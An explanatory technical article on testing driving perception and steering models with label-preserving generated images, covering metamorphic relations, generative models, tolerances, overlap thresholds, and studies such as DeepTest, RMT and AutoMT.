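# Generating label-preserving test images for driving perception models with GANs, diffusion models and metamorphic testing

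## Why test images are made from images with known labels

A driving perception model is software, nearly always a neural network, that turns a vehicle's camera images into information the vehicle can act on, such as where the pedestrians are, which part of the picture is road, or how far to turn the wheel. Developers train these models on photographs with recorded correct answers, called labels, and test them on labelled photographs kept out of training. This works for the conditions that the photographs cover. To test other conditions, a tester can alter a labelled photograph in a way that should leave its label correct, for example by adding rain to a street or changing the colour of a car. The original photograph is the seed image, the altered one is the generated image, and the network being tested is the model under test. If the model answers correctly on the seed image but wrongly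 on the generated image, the tester has found an error without labelling the generated image by hand. This conclusion depends on the label still being correct after the alteration, and sometimes it is not.

### Scarce photographs and expensive labels

Labelled photographs are scarce in the conditions that testers worry about. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, found that of the roughly 10,000 images with a label for every pixel in BDD100K, a large public driving dataset, 23 showed fog and 345 showed night. They also considered the labels on its bad-weather images unreliable. So they built their own set of 4,006 images in fog, darkness, rain and snow. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours in total, partly because people cannot always make out what a foggy or dark photograph shows. The annotators first labelled what they could, then filled the gaps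 using the surrounding video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place.

The same shortage affects steering models. Many of the steering models that researchers test came from a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online-education company. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) found only sunny weather in Udacity's public test recordings.

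In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) tried automatic labelling on 156,345 camera frames and labelled 750 of them by hand. Their best automatic labeller, a large general-purpose vision model called SAM3, averaged 56% against the hand-made labels and only 27% on unlit highways. These scores are mean average precision, which penalises missed objects, spurious objects and badly placed boxes. The automatic labels were good enough to retrain a smaller detector, raising its score from 34% to 50%, but they are much less useful for testing. When the detector and the labeller disagree, a tester cannot tell which is wrong, and the labeller is least accurate in the dark, where the tester most needs to know.

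### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for an input. A new photograph has no oracle until somebody labels it. This is one case of the oracle problem, which is older than automated driving. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still calls the problem a major bottleneck for automated driving.

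*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) illustrates the problem with a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, the answer is hard to check. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a. If the tester runs the program in both directions and the distances differ, the program has a fault, even though nobody knows the true distance.

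A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation: it states how the correct output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a stated way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, an early application to driving images, write it as

$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))$$

where p is the program, i an input, f_I the change to the input and f_O the change that should follow in the output. Take the sine function, for which sin(−x) = −sin(x). Here f_I reverses the sign of the angle and f_O reverses the sign of the result. If a program returns 0.47 for 28 degrees and −0.45 for −28 degrees, at least one of the two values is wrong, and the tester needs no table of sines to know it.

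Now let i be a photograph of a street in sunshine, p a model that outputs a steering angle, and f_I a generator that renders the street in rain. The road bends where it bent before, so f_O leaves the output alone and the relation shrinks to

$$p(f_I(i)) = p(i)$$

with some tolerance in practice, because a slightly different angle may be just as safe. Writing such a relation is a one-time effort, as Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out, and a tester can then apply it to any number of inputs. This is the economic case for the method.

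However, the relation only compares outputs with each other. A program that returned twice the sine would still satisfy sin(−x) = −sin(x), and a detector that misses the same cyclist in sun and in rain is still consistent. When two outputs do conflict, the tester can't tell from the comparison which one is wrong. A labelled seed solves both problems. The tester keeps only seeds that the model gets right, and compares the output on the generated image with the seed's label (after applying f_O, where the relation calls for a change). This still assumes that f_I changed the weather and nothing else that affects the correct answer.

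### What the label is

What "matters to the answer" depends on the model, because labels come in four forms.

An image classifier's label is a class, such as "stop sign". Because the class is a coarse description, most changes to the image leave it true. A stop sign that has moved, faded or gathered snow is still a stop sign.

The label for an object detector is a set of boxes, each with a class and a position. Gohari and colleagues drew a tight box around every recognisable object such as a car, person or traffic light if it was larger than 20 by 20 pixels. A generator can make this label wrong by removing an object, adding one, or moving one by more than its box allows.

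For a segmentation model, the label is a mask that assigns a class to every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues used 19 classes, including road, sidewalk, person and sky. If the generator shifts a kerb by a few pixels, the mask is wrong along the kerb's whole length, although a detector's boxes for the same street might still be correct.

A steering model outputs a command directly, and its label is an angle. In recorded drives, this is the angle the human driver applied at that moment, which is one of several acceptable actions. The label stays correct under many image changes that would invalidate a segmentation mask. For example, adding or removing a roadside tree does not affect the steering angle, but changing a lane marking to curve the other way makes the label wrong.

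### The generators

A programmer can code a crude fog or rain effect by hand. Convincing snow is harder because it has to settle differently on roads, roofs and branches. For such changes, testers mostly use one of three kinds of generative model, which learn from example images.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a latent vector, a list of numbers, into an image. The discriminator classifies each image it receives as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify images more accurately, and the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, a tester can change the latent vector slightly to get a related image. There are far fewer latent vectors to search than possible combinations of pixel values. Some GANs take a photograph as input instead of a latent vector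 alone and translate it, for example from day to night.

A variational autoencoder also has two parts. The encoder compresses an image into the means and variances of a normal distribution with relatively few dimensions, called the latent distribution, and the decoder rebuilds an image from a vector drawn from that distribution. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images, and keeps the latent distributions close to a standard normal one so that newly drawn vectors also produce plausible images. Riccio and Tonella (2022) explain in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that the model poorly rebuilds images unlike its training data. Several validators, programs that accept or reject generated images before testing, therefore use a large rebuilding error as a warning.

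A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that developers have added to images. To make a new image, it starts from noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a text prompt or an outline. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose using Stable Diffusion, a widely available diffusion model, to vary the weather, surroundings and lane markings in road photographs. They want the variations to stay within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive.

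In their basic forms, all three kinds of generator learn to produce images that resemble their training images, but that training does not reward them for keeping a particular pedestrian on a particular kerb.

### Valid, realistic and label-preserving images

A generated image can therefore look excellent and still be useless as a test. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently assign it a label from the task. They distinguish validity from realism, because a digitally altered dog may look absurd and still be recognisable as a dog. They check separately whether the seed's label still applies. In their study it often did not, even for images that people accepted as valid. Below, a label-preserving image is a valid image for which the seed's label is still correct.

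Take a seed that shows a pedestrian at a crossing, with a box around her as its label.

- The generator renders the street in snow, the picture looks like a photograph, and the pedestrian stands where she stood. The image is realistic and label-preserving, and a detector that misses her has failed.
- The snow scene is just as convincing, but the pedestrian has vanished under it. Anyone can label this picture with confidence (an empty crossing), so it is valid and realistic. The seed's label is now wrong.
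- A filter draws white strokes across the photograph to represent rain. Nobody would take it for a photograph, yet the pedestrian is plainly visible. The image is unrealistic and label-preserving. A failure on it is a real error, though possibly one that no camera will ever provoke.
- The generator adds fog so dense that a person cannot tell whether anybody is at the crossing. The picture may be quite realistic, since real fog does this too, but it is invalid as a test of pedestrian detection.

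Image translation can also add objects that were not in the original. *Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) describes a method that turned day photographs into night images and reused the car boxes unchanged, based on the observation that cars mostly kept their position and shape. That is reasonable for cars, but *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) reports that day-to-night translation tends to add headlights, taillights and traffic lights in the background, outside the boxes that earlier methods protected. The copied label has no box for an added traffic light, so a detector that correctly finds the light is scored as making an error. Both works concern training data, where a wrong label is one bad example among thousands, whereas in a test it adds directly to the failure count.

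### How changed labels inflate the failure count

A reported failure is a generated image on which the model's output breaks the metamorphic relation. It is a true failure if the image is label-preserving, because the model is then wrong, and a false alarm if the label changed or the image is invalid.

In a hypothetical test, a tester takes 1,000 street photographs, each with one pedestrian whom the model detects, and uses a generator to render them all in snow. The generator erases the pedestrian from 50 of the images. The tester doesn't know this and still expects a pedestrian in every image, so if the model correctly detects no one in those 50, the tester would record 50 false alarms.

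| Generated images | Total | Model finds a pedestrian | Model finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian still there | 950 | 912 | 38 |
| Pedestrian erased | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 914 | 86 |

The tester reports 86 failures, a rate of 8.6%. Only 38 of them are real misses, which is 4% of the 950 usable images. The other 48 are correct answers that the tester counts as failures. In the second row, the model also detects two pedestrians who aren't there, and the tester counts these errors as passes.

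A generator that spoils one image in twenty has therefore more than doubled the apparent failure rate. The distortion grows as the model improves. If retraining halves the misses to 19 and nothing else changes, the tester reports 67 failures, of which 28% are true, down from 44%. A tester comparing the two versions would see only a modest improvement, even though the model misses half as often.

Terragni describes a manual check of 937 broken relations found in tests of language models. About 62% were real failures. Some of the rest arose because a rewording had accidentally changed the meaning of the text, much as a snow generator might erase a pedestrian. The share of real failures may be different for images, and it depends heavily on the generator and the task.

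### Single images and whole vehicles

The tests described here use images that the model's output does not influence. Ul Haq and colleagues call this offline testing, and others call it open-loop testing. In online, or closed-loop, testing, the model drives a vehicle, usually in a simulator, and each steering command affects the next image. The tester looks for collisions or lane departures instead of wrong labels.

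Offline and online tests can disagree, mostly because offline tests miss safety violations. Ul Haq and colleagues tested three Udacity steering models both ways in more than 700 scenarios. Large offline prediction errors always went with severe safety violations online, but many online violations occurred without a large offline error, because small deviations accumulated as the car drove. The team also looked for conditions under which offline testing could replace online testing, but found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%. For these models, the absence of large errors on recorded images was therefore weak evidence of safe driving.

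There is another gap when a perception module is part of a larger system, because the planning software may compensate for a missed object or make the consequences worse. Practitioners surveyed in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) therefore use open-loop tests mainly for individual components such as perception, and closed-loop tests for system behaviour. For planners, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds that rankings based on newer, safety-focused open-loop scores are similar to those from closed-loop driving, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but on a sample of only eight.

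## Deciding which outputs a change should leave the same

"Adding snow should not change the output" is too vague to test. A detector returns classes, positions and sizes, a driving model may return a speed as well as a steering angle, and snow should affect some of these and not others. Before making any image, the tester therefore writes down which photographs qualify as seeds, what the generator will change and how strongly, what should happen to each output, and how large a deviation still counts as a pass. For a pedestrian detector, the entry for snow might read:

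- Seeds: daytime photographs of dry streets in which every labelled pedestrian is fully visible and at least 40 pixels tall.
- Change: falling snow and a thin white cover on the ground, light enough that a person still sees every pedestrian.
- Expected output: the same pedestrians, in the same places, and no new ones.
- Tolerance: each detected box overlaps its label by at least half, on a measure defined below.

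Deciding in advance which outputs should stay the same, and within what tolerance, tells the tester what the generator must preserve, such as every pedestrian in the image. It also guards against bias, because a tester who picks the tolerance after seeing the results can get almost any failure rate.

### Outputs that stay and outputs that move

An output is invariant under a change if it should stay the same, and equivariant if it should change correspondingly. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues want every requirement of this kind to state which applies to each output. Their example is an object that moves within the image.

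In an image 1,280 pixels wide, a car's box runs from x = 360 to 460 and from y = 300 to 360. Shifting the image 40 pixels to the right should move the box to x = 400 to 500, but its width, its height and the class "car" should stay the same. The detector should also find the same objects as before, except at the right-hand edge, where the shift pushes objects partly or fully out of the frame and the tester has to trim or delete their boxes.

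Mirroring the original image changes each x to 1,280 − x, so the car's box ends up between 820 and 920. It also negates the steering angle. Most class labels stay the same, but a "turn left" sign becomes a "turn right" sign. Mirroring also moves traffic to the other side of the road, which puts the image outside the operational design domain of a car built only for right-hand traffic.

The table applies the same reasoning to six changes. It has a column for speed because several of the models below predict it.

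| Change | Class | Boxes | Pixel mask | Steering angle | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | same | same | same | same, within a tolerance | same or lower |
| Night | same | same, if objects are still visible | same, if edges are still visible | same, within a tolerance | lower |
| Fog | same, if the object is still visible | hidden objects drop out | hidden regions have no usable label | same, if the road is still visible | lower |
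| Snow | same | same, unless snow covers an object | same, if snow-covered road still counts as road | same only for gentle driving | lower |
| Added car | same, if it hides nothing important | old boxes plus a new one | changes where the car stands | depends on where the car stands | same or lower |
| Mirroring | same, except for arrows and writing | mirrored | mirrored | opposite sign | same |

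### Changes that call for different driving

Adding snow to an image doesn't change a classifier's label, but it may change the correct output of a driving model because snow lowers friction. The braking distance from speed v is v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 50 km/h, this is about 14 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and about 49 metres on packed snow (μ = 0.2). To stop within 14 metres on the snow, the car would have to slow to 27 km/h. A metamorphic relation that requires the same speed in both images would therefore count slowing down, the safer output, as a failure.

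It is less clear whether the steering angle should stay the same when snow is added to an image. The shape of the road mostly determines the angle through a bend, so keeping the same angle is defensible at low speed. But the label is the angle a driver used on a dry road, at dry-road speed, and a sharp turn at that speed could send the car sliding on snow. The tester can keep the relation by excluding seed images of such turns.

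Suppose the seed image shows a pedestrian 80 metres away and the generator adds fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres. The detector's original label is now wrong because the pedestrian can't be seen in the image. For a model that predicts speed, the metamorphic relation should require a lower speed than for the seed image, even though the pedestrian is hidden, because a driver who can see only 50 metres ahead must be able to stop within that distance.

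### Using human sight to set the limit

Most entries in the table hold only up to some strength of rain or fog. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose finding the limit by experiment. If a change doesn't affect what people recognise in an image, it shouldn't affect the model either. They call the range of such changes the human-tolerated range.

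To measure it, they first needed a scale for how much an image has changed. The setting of the filter won't do, because the same increase in brightness can ruin a bright picture and improve a dark one. They built their scale from two existing measures of image quality. Visual signal-to-noise ratio indicates whether people could notice the change at all. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and equals 1 when the quality is as good as the original's. The amount of visual change is then

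$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image} \\ 1 - \text{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

About 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". The team tested eight changes, including frost, blur and brightness, using 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each change and five people per image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers sorted the pairs by Δ_v and looked for the value at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals, which was 0.84 for frost. Up to that value, they require a model to be at least as accurate on frosted images as on clean ones.

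None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, scored 99.57% on the original images and 99.07% on the images with frost added.

The proposal replaces an arbitrary limit with a measured one, but it omits much of what matters for driving. The limit applies to one task and one kind of photograph. On the small, blurry pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the frost limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Telling cars from other things is also much easier than drawing a box around a distant cyclist, and the team left detectors for later work. Their scale suits noise, blur and changes of contrast or colour, but not an added car or snow that buries a kerb. The 200-millisecond glimpse, chosen to make the comparison with machines fair, probably gives a narrower range than a longer look would.

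The requirement also applies only to what a human can see. In fog too thick for anyone to see through, no particular detector output is required. The vehicle still has to do something, so the tester needs a separate requirement for its behavior.

### Tolerances for steering angles

Almost any change to the pixels moves a steering prediction slightly, so the relation needs an error bound δ:

$$|p(x') - p(x)| \le \delta$$

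Here x is the seed image and x′ is the generated image. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, set the bound δ to 1.39 degrees. They took DeepRoad's 10-degree bound, the smallest it uses to count failures, and scaled it from the steering wheel's range of ±180 degrees to the road wheels' range of ±25 degrees.

The share of images that fail a test can depend heavily on how much deviation the test allows. In one test, a generator replaced roadside buildings with trees, which should not change the steering. For the same images and predictions, a driving model built on the VGG16 network broke this relation on 68% of the images with no deviation allowed, 42% with 10% allowed, and 5% with 50% allowed.

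Scaling an earlier bound keeps two studies comparable but doesn't show how far the car would drift, which a tester can estimate from geometry. If a car with wheelbase L holds a steering error δ over a distance d, it moves sideways by roughly d² tan δ/(2L). With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, an error of 1.39 degrees held for 20 metres displaces the car by about 1.8 metres, which is half a lane. If the error lasts only a tenth of a second at 50 km/h, the displacement is less than a centimetre. A bound that is acceptable for an error lasting one frame may therefore be far too loose for an error that snow causes in every frame, and a test on single images cannot distinguish the two.

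### Overlap thresholds for boxes

For boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The tester pairs each labelled box with a detected box of the same class and accepts the pair if the IoU reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is common, and 0.75 is strict. The same ratio, computed on sets of pixels, works for segmentation masks.

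The shifted car's label now runs from x = 400 to 500 and y = 300 to 360. Suppose the detector places the car at x = 420 to 520, with the same y values.

- Each box covers 100 × 60 = 6,000 square pixels.
- They share 80 × 60 = 4,800.
- Together they cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200.
- The IoU is 4,800/7,200, or about 0.67.

The detector passes at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75. If the tester had forgotten to move the label, the overlap would have been 40 × 60 = 2,400 out of a union of 9,600, an IoU of 0.25, and the tester's mistake would have made the detector fail at both thresholds.

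The same pixel error also lowers IoU more for small objects. A sideways error of 5 pixels lowers IoU to 0.90 for this car, but to 0.60 for a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide. If a generator shifts everything in the image by a few pixels, a strict threshold will produce false alarms mostly for distant pedestrians.

### Turning traffic rules into relations

So far the tester has derived each relation by thinking about the scene. Deng and colleagues take relations from traffic rules instead, with a framework they call rule-based metamorphic testing (RMT). The tester types an if-then sentence in ordinary English, for example that a car must cut its speed by 30% or more if somebody is standing at the roadside. A parser matches the nouns to a list of things found in traffic scenes, so that "person" also counts as "pedestrian". It maps the verb to one of three edits: add, remove or replace. From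 the second half of the sentence it builds an inequality. If x₁ is the predicted speed on the seed and x₂ the predicted speed on the generated image, this rule becomes

$$\frac{x_1 - x_2}{x_1} \ge 0.30$$

A rule can also have two steps, such as requiring the car to slow down for a pedestrian and to slow down more when the pedestrian is closer.

The team wrote seven rules, three of them based on driver handbooks from New South Wales, California and Germany. They generated 3,846 images from 942 road photographs and tested three driving models. When RMT added a pedestrian at the roadside, the model based on ResNet101 broke the rule "slow down" on 13% of images. When the rule required a reduction of at least 10%, the model broke it on 89%, because the speed it predicted was usually only very slightly lower.

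Another model, Epoch, broke the plain rule on 55% of images, close to what one would expect if the pedestrian had no effect and the prediction moved up or down at random. A model that ignores pedestrians can therefore pass a "slow down" rule with no minimum about half the time. The 30% minimum, however, was the team's own addition to the handbook rule.

Deng and colleagues also asked 64 people, nearly all experienced drivers, to rate 345 pairs of images on a seven-point scale. The raters found the images fairly realistic, with average scores of about 6 for added pedestrians and signs and 4.7 for buildings turned into trees. They also judged whether the VGG16 model's new prediction was reasonable, without knowing whether that prediction broke the rule.

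For most rules, drivers found the predictions that broke the relation reasonable, giving them a median rating of 6 out of 7. Only the tree rule and the night rule scored lower, with averages of about 4 and 5. These ratings mostly count against the paper's conclusion that the raters confirmed the violations as likely errors. However, the sample contained few violations (about 5% of the cases with an added pedestrian), so the evidence is weak either way.

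The mismatch may arise because a handbook rule describes how to drive in one situation, whereas a metamorphic relation compares two. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property, one that every correct program satisfies. "Slow down when a pedestrian appears" is good advice but not a necessary property, because a correct driving model need not slow down further for somebody on the pavement if the car is already moving very slowly.

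### Relations drafted by language models

Language models can draft metamorphic relations from traffic rules. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 38 German and 72 Californian rules. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) each turned a rule into a sentence in the form "given this road, when this change happens, then the car should do this". GPT-4o then checked whether the rule mentions every part of the draft, whether the draft fits the rule, and whether the draft's parts are consistent with one another, answering yes or no each time. For each rule, the draft with the fewest "no" answers went into a database.

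Three experts in metamorphic testing compared the chosen relations with the original rules. They agreed or strongly agreed that the relation matched the rule in 93.3% of ratings for the German rules and 94.4% for the Californian rules. Some of their objections were that a relation ignored the car's current speed. One relation had the car slow down whenever a 50 km/h sign appeared, even if it was doing 40. Another had the car keep its current speed at a green light, so a stationary car would never move off. Liang and colleagues handle this when choosing seeds, by applying the speed-limit relation only to cars above the limit and the green-light relation only to moving cars. The same precaution would help with handwritten rules.

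A relation can match the traffic rules and still give poor results. When 15 licensed drivers judged the model's driving on 118 generated tests, they agreed with the relation's result in 66.2% of cases. In 14.8% of cases, about a third of the reported failures, the model broke the relation but the drivers saw nothing wrong. In the other 19%, the model satisfied the relation but the drivers objected. In one of those cases, the model slowed down for an added red light, but the drivers expected it to stop.

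In another disagreement, the generator added snow and the relation required a lower speed, but the model kept its speed, which the drivers thought was safe. Liang and colleagues maintain that a car should slow down in snow. The friction calculation supports them for packed snow, but snow that hasn't settled on the road may leave the braking distance nearly unchanged, so the relation needed to specify how much snow lay on the road. The drivers' judgments are not a firm standard either, since the drivers agreed only modestly with one another.

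Without a rule book, language models seem to do worse. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for five relations each for an automated parking function. Experts rated the relations' correctness at an average of 3.2 out of 5 for GPT-3.5 and 3.4 for GPT-4. One of GPT-4's relations is that the car should reach the same parked position in rain or snow as in clear weather, adjusting its approach for safety. This invariant is sensible because it fixes the final position but lets the speed and path vary. However, a tester can check it only by letting the car finish parking.

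Both experiments used older language models, so newer ones may write better drafts. Zheng and colleagues, whose survey covers 93 studies, say the checking is still necessary. They report that language models find correct relations that human testers had missed, but also produce many that sound plausible and are wrong. They describe one remedy, tried on the driving simulator CARLA, in which the language model fills in a set of patterns and experts review the results.

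The AutoMT figures suggest that testers should try each relation on a few dozen seeds before using it. Experts who compared relations with rule texts approved more than nine in ten, while drivers who looked at the resulting tests disagreed with a third of the verdicts. Some of that gap comes from poor images and from the tolerances, but a tester who reviews only the wording will miss it.

### The seed's prediction or its true label

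The tester can compare the output with the seed's true label or with the model's own prediction on the seed, adjusting either one if the relation requires a different output. For a classifier and an image change that should preserve the class, the two checks compare as follows.

| Answer on the seed | Answer on the generated image | Against the seed's prediction | Against the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
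| correct | correct | pass | pass |
| correct | wrong | failure | failure |
| wrong | correct | failure | pass |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | pass | failure |

In their first proposal, Hu and colleagues give an example of the third row. They added noise too faint for people to see to a street photograph and ran the object detector YOLOv4 on both versions. On the noisy copy, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light, but it also found a car that it had missed on the original. Both changes count as failures when checked against the seed's predictions, but only the sign error does when checked against the true labels. The newly found car is still useful information, because if invisible noise can make the detector find a car, it can presumably also make it miss one.

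Comparing with the model's prediction for the seed image needs no labels, so a tester can do it on any amount of unlabelled road footage. In their later study, Hu and colleagues therefore define two requirements, one for staying correct and one for staying consistent, each with its own human limit. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and the consistency of their answers held up to 0.91.

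If a classifier's tester keeps only the seeds that the model gets right, only the first two rows remain and the checks agree. When the checks use tolerances, they can still disagree, because an accepted prediction may not be exact. Suppose the label is 5.0 degrees, the model predicts 6.2 on the seed and 7.3 on the generated image, and the tolerance is 1.39. The seed prediction is close enough to the label to pass. The second prediction passes the check against the first, since they differ by 1.1 degrees, but fails the check against the label, which is 2.3 degrees away. In general, two deviations each within δ can add up to 2δ. The driving models that Deng and colleagues tested were off by about 2.7 degrees on average on real photographs, nearly twice their tolerance, so many of the seeds would have failed a check against the label before anyone altered them.

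The gap between the model's prediction and the human's speed matters most for relations that require a change in speed. Suppose a human drove at 40 km/h on the seed, where the model predicts 46. The generator adds a pedestrian, and the model predicts 43. This satisfies the relation, yet the model would drive past the pedestrian faster than the human drove on the empty road. RMT and AutoMT both compare the model's predictions with each other, so this model would pass a plain "slow down" rule in RMT.

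## Altering images with coded filters and pasted objects

After writing down the relation and its tolerance, the tester can make images most predictably with ordinary code, which either changes pixel values by a formula or cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another. The tester can read this code to work out which pixels will move, change colour or disappear. A trained generator has no such formula, so the tester has to inspect its results.

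### What the code says about the label

Much of this work goes back to *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a tool for testing steering models. It alters road photographs in nine ways, which differ in how they affect the label.

Brightness filters add a constant to every pixel value, and contrast filters multiply every value by a constant. Neither moves anything in the image, so bounding boxes, masks and steering angles stay correct as long as the objects remain visible.

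Translation, scaling, shearing and rotation move pixels to new coordinates:

$$x' = ax + by + t_x, \qquad y' = cx + dy + t_y$$

The tester knows the six constants and can use them to move a box or mask in the same way as the image. Even small changes can make this necessary. If an image is rotated by 3 degrees about its centre, a pedestrian who is 500 pixels from the centre moves by about 26 pixels. If she is 20 pixels wide, she may end up entirely outside her old box.

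A steering angle has no position in the image, so the formula cannot update it. If the code shifts the image 100 pixels to the right, the largest shift in DeepTest, the road appears where it would if the car were pointing too far left. The car should then steer right, by an amount that depends on the camera and the road.

The last three changes are blur, fog and rain. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which barely affects a nearby car but can erase a distant pedestrian. Tian and colleagues created fog and rain by combining Photoshop filters. All three changes leave the road's shape the same, so the steering label stays correct as long as the road is visible.

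### How DeepTest searches and counts

DeepTest chooses images by neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one image in a set activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output, scaled against the rest of its layer, exceeds 0.2. Neuron coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where testers try to run every line of a program. The tool applies two random changes to an image and keeps the result if it activates neurons that no earlier image activated.

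Tian and colleagues tried this on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three steering models from the Udacity competition. In Chauffeur's image-processing network, 100 seed images activated 46% of the neurons. This rose to 75% with 7,000 altered copies, each with one change, while the search reached 88% with only 254 images.

It is less clear that higher coverage finds more errors. As support, the team reports that coverage correlates with steering angle, but the rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch and only about −0.1 for the other two models. Even a strong correlation would show only that the level of neuron activity varies with steering angle.

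To decide what counts as a failure, DeepTest compares the model's answer with the human driver's angle, and allows some error:

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human's angle for seed i, θₜᵢ is the model's angle on the altered image, and MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on unaltered photographs. The tester chooses λ.

Under this rule, a less accurate model gets an easier test. The paper reports mean squared errors of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch, on a scale where 1 represents 25 degrees. If these figures are taken at face value, λ = 5 allows an error of 12.5 degrees for Rambo and nearly 18 degrees for Epoch, so their failure counts are not comparable. The rule also doesn't exclude seeds on which the model's error already exceeded the allowed amount.

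Shifts and rotations can change the correct steering angle, so Tian and colleagues added a check for all changes except fog, rain and the combinations found by the search. They counted failures at a given setting, such as a 3-degree rotation, only if the model's mean squared error at that setting stayed close to its error on the unaltered images. This removes many false alarms, but it uses the model under test to judge whether the label is still correct. If a harmless shift caused large errors on most images, the check would discard those failures.

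At λ = 5, the three models together produced 6,339 reported failures. The team then looked for false alarms by hand.

| Change | Reported failures | Judged to be false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 330 | 27 (8.2%) |
| Rain | 741 | 23 (3.1%) |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 (0.8%) |
| Combinations found by the search | 820 | 46 (5.6%) |
| All | 6,339 | 130 (2.1%) |

The overall rate of 2.1% is low, but the tool's own developers did the judging, and they call the check subjective and approximate. Nearly two thirds of all failures came from one model, Rambo, in fog. The totals also depend heavily on λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 cuts fog failures from 9,018 to 2,801 and rain failures from 6,133 to 63.

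### Artificial fog and rain

An obvious objection to these results is that the fog and rain don't look real. Tian and colleagues concede that their images may not be exactly reproducible in reality, since real rain varies with the sun's position and the size and angle of the drops.

For fog, the difference is easy to work out. Real fog hides things according to their distance d, roughly as

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

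where J is the colour of an object in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, β is its density and I is the colour that reaches the camera. If β is 0.06 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast, one at 50 metres keeps 5%, and one at 80 metres keeps less than 1%. A simple filter has no distances to work with. It might mix in 50% grey everywhere, which makes nearby cars too faint and leaves a pedestrian 80 metres away far too clear.

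The pedestrian's label is still correct in the artificial image, although realistic fog would have hidden her. The image's artificial look is therefore no evidence that a failure is a false alarm, but the model's result on the grey image doesn't show how it would do in real fog.

Rambo takes as input the differences between three consecutive frames. A filter that generates its effect separately for each frame can create differences that real weather would not, and these could mislead Rambo even though each frame is labeled correctly. Tian and colleagues did not investigate whether this explains Rambo's 4,112 fog failures.

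### Small changes that add up

DeepTest's search puts each successful image back into the queue, where it can receive two more changes. After five successes in a row, an image has ten changes, and the published procedure sets no limit on the total. Each step may look harmless compared with the previous image, but the accumulated changes can make the original label wrong.

For example, a grey road might have a pixel value of 120 and a lane marking a value of 180, in an image whose values cannot exceed 255. The code brightens the image four times, by 40 each time.

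| Total brightness added | Road | Lane marking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 180 | 60 |
| 40 | 160 | 220 | 60 |
| 80 | 200 | 255 | 55 |
| 120 | 240 | 255 | 15 |
| 160 | 255 | 255 | 0 |

After the fourth step the marking has vanished, and no later change can bring it back.

To prevent this, the tester should measure each image against the seed and not against the previous image. If x₀ is the seed and x_k is the image after k changes, the limit is

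$$\max_j |x_k(j) - x_0(j)| \le \epsilon$$

where j runs over all the pixels. A limit on each step alone would let the image drift by up to kε.

An image can stay within a limit on the total change and still lose a marking. Suppose the code darkens the white image by 135. The road returns to its original 120, but the marking also becomes 120, which is only 60 from its original value. The image passes a limit of 60 although the marking is gone. The tester can catch this by applying the limit after every change, because the road in the white image differed from the seed by 135. Limiting the number of changes also makes such losses less likely.

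Pixel differences are a poor measure of shifts and rotations, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change some pixel values a lot while hardly changing the label. It makes more sense to limit the total distance or angle, and to allow only one shift or rotation per image.

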